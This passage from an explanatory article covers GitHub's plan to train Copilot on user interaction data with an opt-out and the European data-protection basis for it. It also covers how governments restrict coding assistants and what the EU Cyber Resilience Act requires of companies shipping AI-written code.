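According to GitHub, the data can include prompts, suggestions that the user accepted or changed, code around the cursor, comments, file names and project structure. The company said it had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and had seen programmers accept more of Copilot's suggestions as a result. It may share the data with Microsoft and other companies in the same group, but not with outside AI companies for their own training.

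Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and repositories owned by enterprise customers are exempt. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are also exempt, according to heise online's *GitHub will train Copilot models with user data in the future*. GitHub kept the settings of people who had previously refused to let it use such data to improve its products.

GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies stored on its servers. Private code can still reach the training data through Copilot. If a developer opens a private file and asks Copilot to finish a function, the prompt and the surrounding code become interaction data, which GitHub may use for training unless the developer has opted out.

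The person using Copilot controls the opt-out setting but may not own the code. A freelance programmer with a Pro account could work on a client's files from outside GitHub and expose parts of them without the client knowing that opting out was possible. Opting out later stops further collection, but GitHub did not promise in its announcement to retrain models already trained on the earlier data.

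Washington State University dealt with this by restricting which accounts its staff may use. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only through Business or Enterprise licences that the university manages. Anyone who wants to use a personal plan must first turn off AI training and get written permission. The reasoning is the same as in the French and German advice, which is that an organisation can check the settings on accounts it controls.

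Individual users had to opt out themselves. In Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), a developer who used Copilot at work admitted paying little attention to how GitHub handled interaction data, and had believed that no plan allowed training on it. Many people never change a default setting, so an opt-out will probably bring GitHub much more data than asking for consent would have. The data will also include code from people who never made a decision.

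### The legal basis in Europe

European data-protection law does not always require consent. GitHub relies on "legitimate interest" for users in Britain and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). A company can use this basis if it needs the personal data for a lawful purpose and its interests are not outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned, who can object.

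Much code contains no personal data, but a comment may name a colleague, and a test file may contain real customers' addresses. GitHub says it filters out sensitive data and removes identifying details where possible. An authority examining the policy would want to know how well the filters work and whether GitHub could get similar results with less data. It might also ask about the customers in the test file, who have no Copilot account and so no setting to change.

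The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify AI training in some cases. It issued this opinion more than a year before GitHub's change and left each case to the national authorities. GitHub's notice does not mention approval from any authority, but companies generally do not need prior approval to rely on legitimate interest.

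### Governments as customers

Governments also buy coding assistants, and can refuse products that don't meet their conditions. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Britain's Government Digital Service offered 2,500 licences for a trial across central government (Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial*). It later advised departments to consider the whole system around a tool. Computer Weekly's *GDS publishes guidance on AI coding assistants* reports that an assistant may create unacceptable risks if programmers write, maintain and release a public service from the same environment. Separating these stages gives a department more chances to catch a mistake.

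The British Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* requires human oversight and applies the department's existing security standards to AI-assisted work. Defra, the environment department, requires AI-written code to pass the same security checks as code written by people. These rules bind the departments' teams but place no legal duty on GitHub.

The best-known American restriction applied to Microsoft Copilot, a general chat assistant, rather than GitHub Copilot. In March 2024 Catherine Szpindor, then chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives, told congressional offices that staff could not use Microsoft Copilot. The House's cybersecurity office feared that the tool would send House data to cloud services the House had not approved. The ban was a customer's precaution and did not follow a finding that Microsoft had leaked anything.

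In September 2025 House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that staff would get access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, with up to 6,000 licences in a pilot programme. This was only partly a reversal, though news reports described it as one, because the House had blocked the ordinary commercial version and later accepted a business product with stronger data protection. Microsoft had said at the time of the ban that it was preparing tools to meet government security requirements, so the ban may have worked as a purchasing condition should.

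The relevant US federal programme for GitHub Copilot is FedRAMP, which sets security standards for cloud services and lets agencies reuse each other's assessments. In April 2026 GitHub announced that the computers and models serving US government customers met FedRAMP's Moderate standard, which is for information whose loss or exposure could cause serious but not catastrophic harm. It also began letting customers keep Copilot's processing within the United States or the EU (GitHub's *Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available* (2026)).

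Both options are off by default, and each request made under them costs 10% more, so 1,000 ordinary requests count as 1,100. Google's Gemini models were not available under either option at launch. FedRAMP deals with how a service protects the data it receives. Copilot's suggestions can still contain security flaws, so an agency that buys the approved version has to review the code as carefully as before.

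### The Cyber Resilience Act

Lawfare expects vibe-coded software to reach widely distributed applications and warns that weak quality control may create legal risks. In the EU, those risks come largely from the Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024. The act covers most software and connected devices sold there and makes manufacturers responsible for their security. It has no separate standard for AI-written code, so a company cannot excuse a flaw because an assistant wrote the code.

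Suppose the Lisbon company uses a coding assistant to write half of its photo editor, which customers install on their phones. The Act requires the company to assess the security risks, design the editor to address them, and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The company must also list the editor's main packages and choose third-party ones carefully, so it should notice if the assistant has recommended one that does not exist. It must fix vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the editor, normally at least five years.

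Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but under the Act's timetable the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These deadlines are hard to meet if nobody at the company understands the code, which is a practical reason to follow the agencies' advice on review.

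National authorities can order a company to fix or withdraw an insecure product. They can also fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main security requirements. They must consider the company's size, so the Lisbon firm would be very unlikely to face the maximum.

GitHub would probably have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act for the security of the Copilot software that programmers install, but the company that sells a finished product is responsible for that product. The Act generally does not cover software that an organisation writes only for its own use. The NCSC expects AI to lead more businesses to replace some of the online services they rent with their own programs. A shop that vibe-codes its own stock system may have duties under data-protection law if the system holds customers' details, but the Act does not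 require it to check the code.
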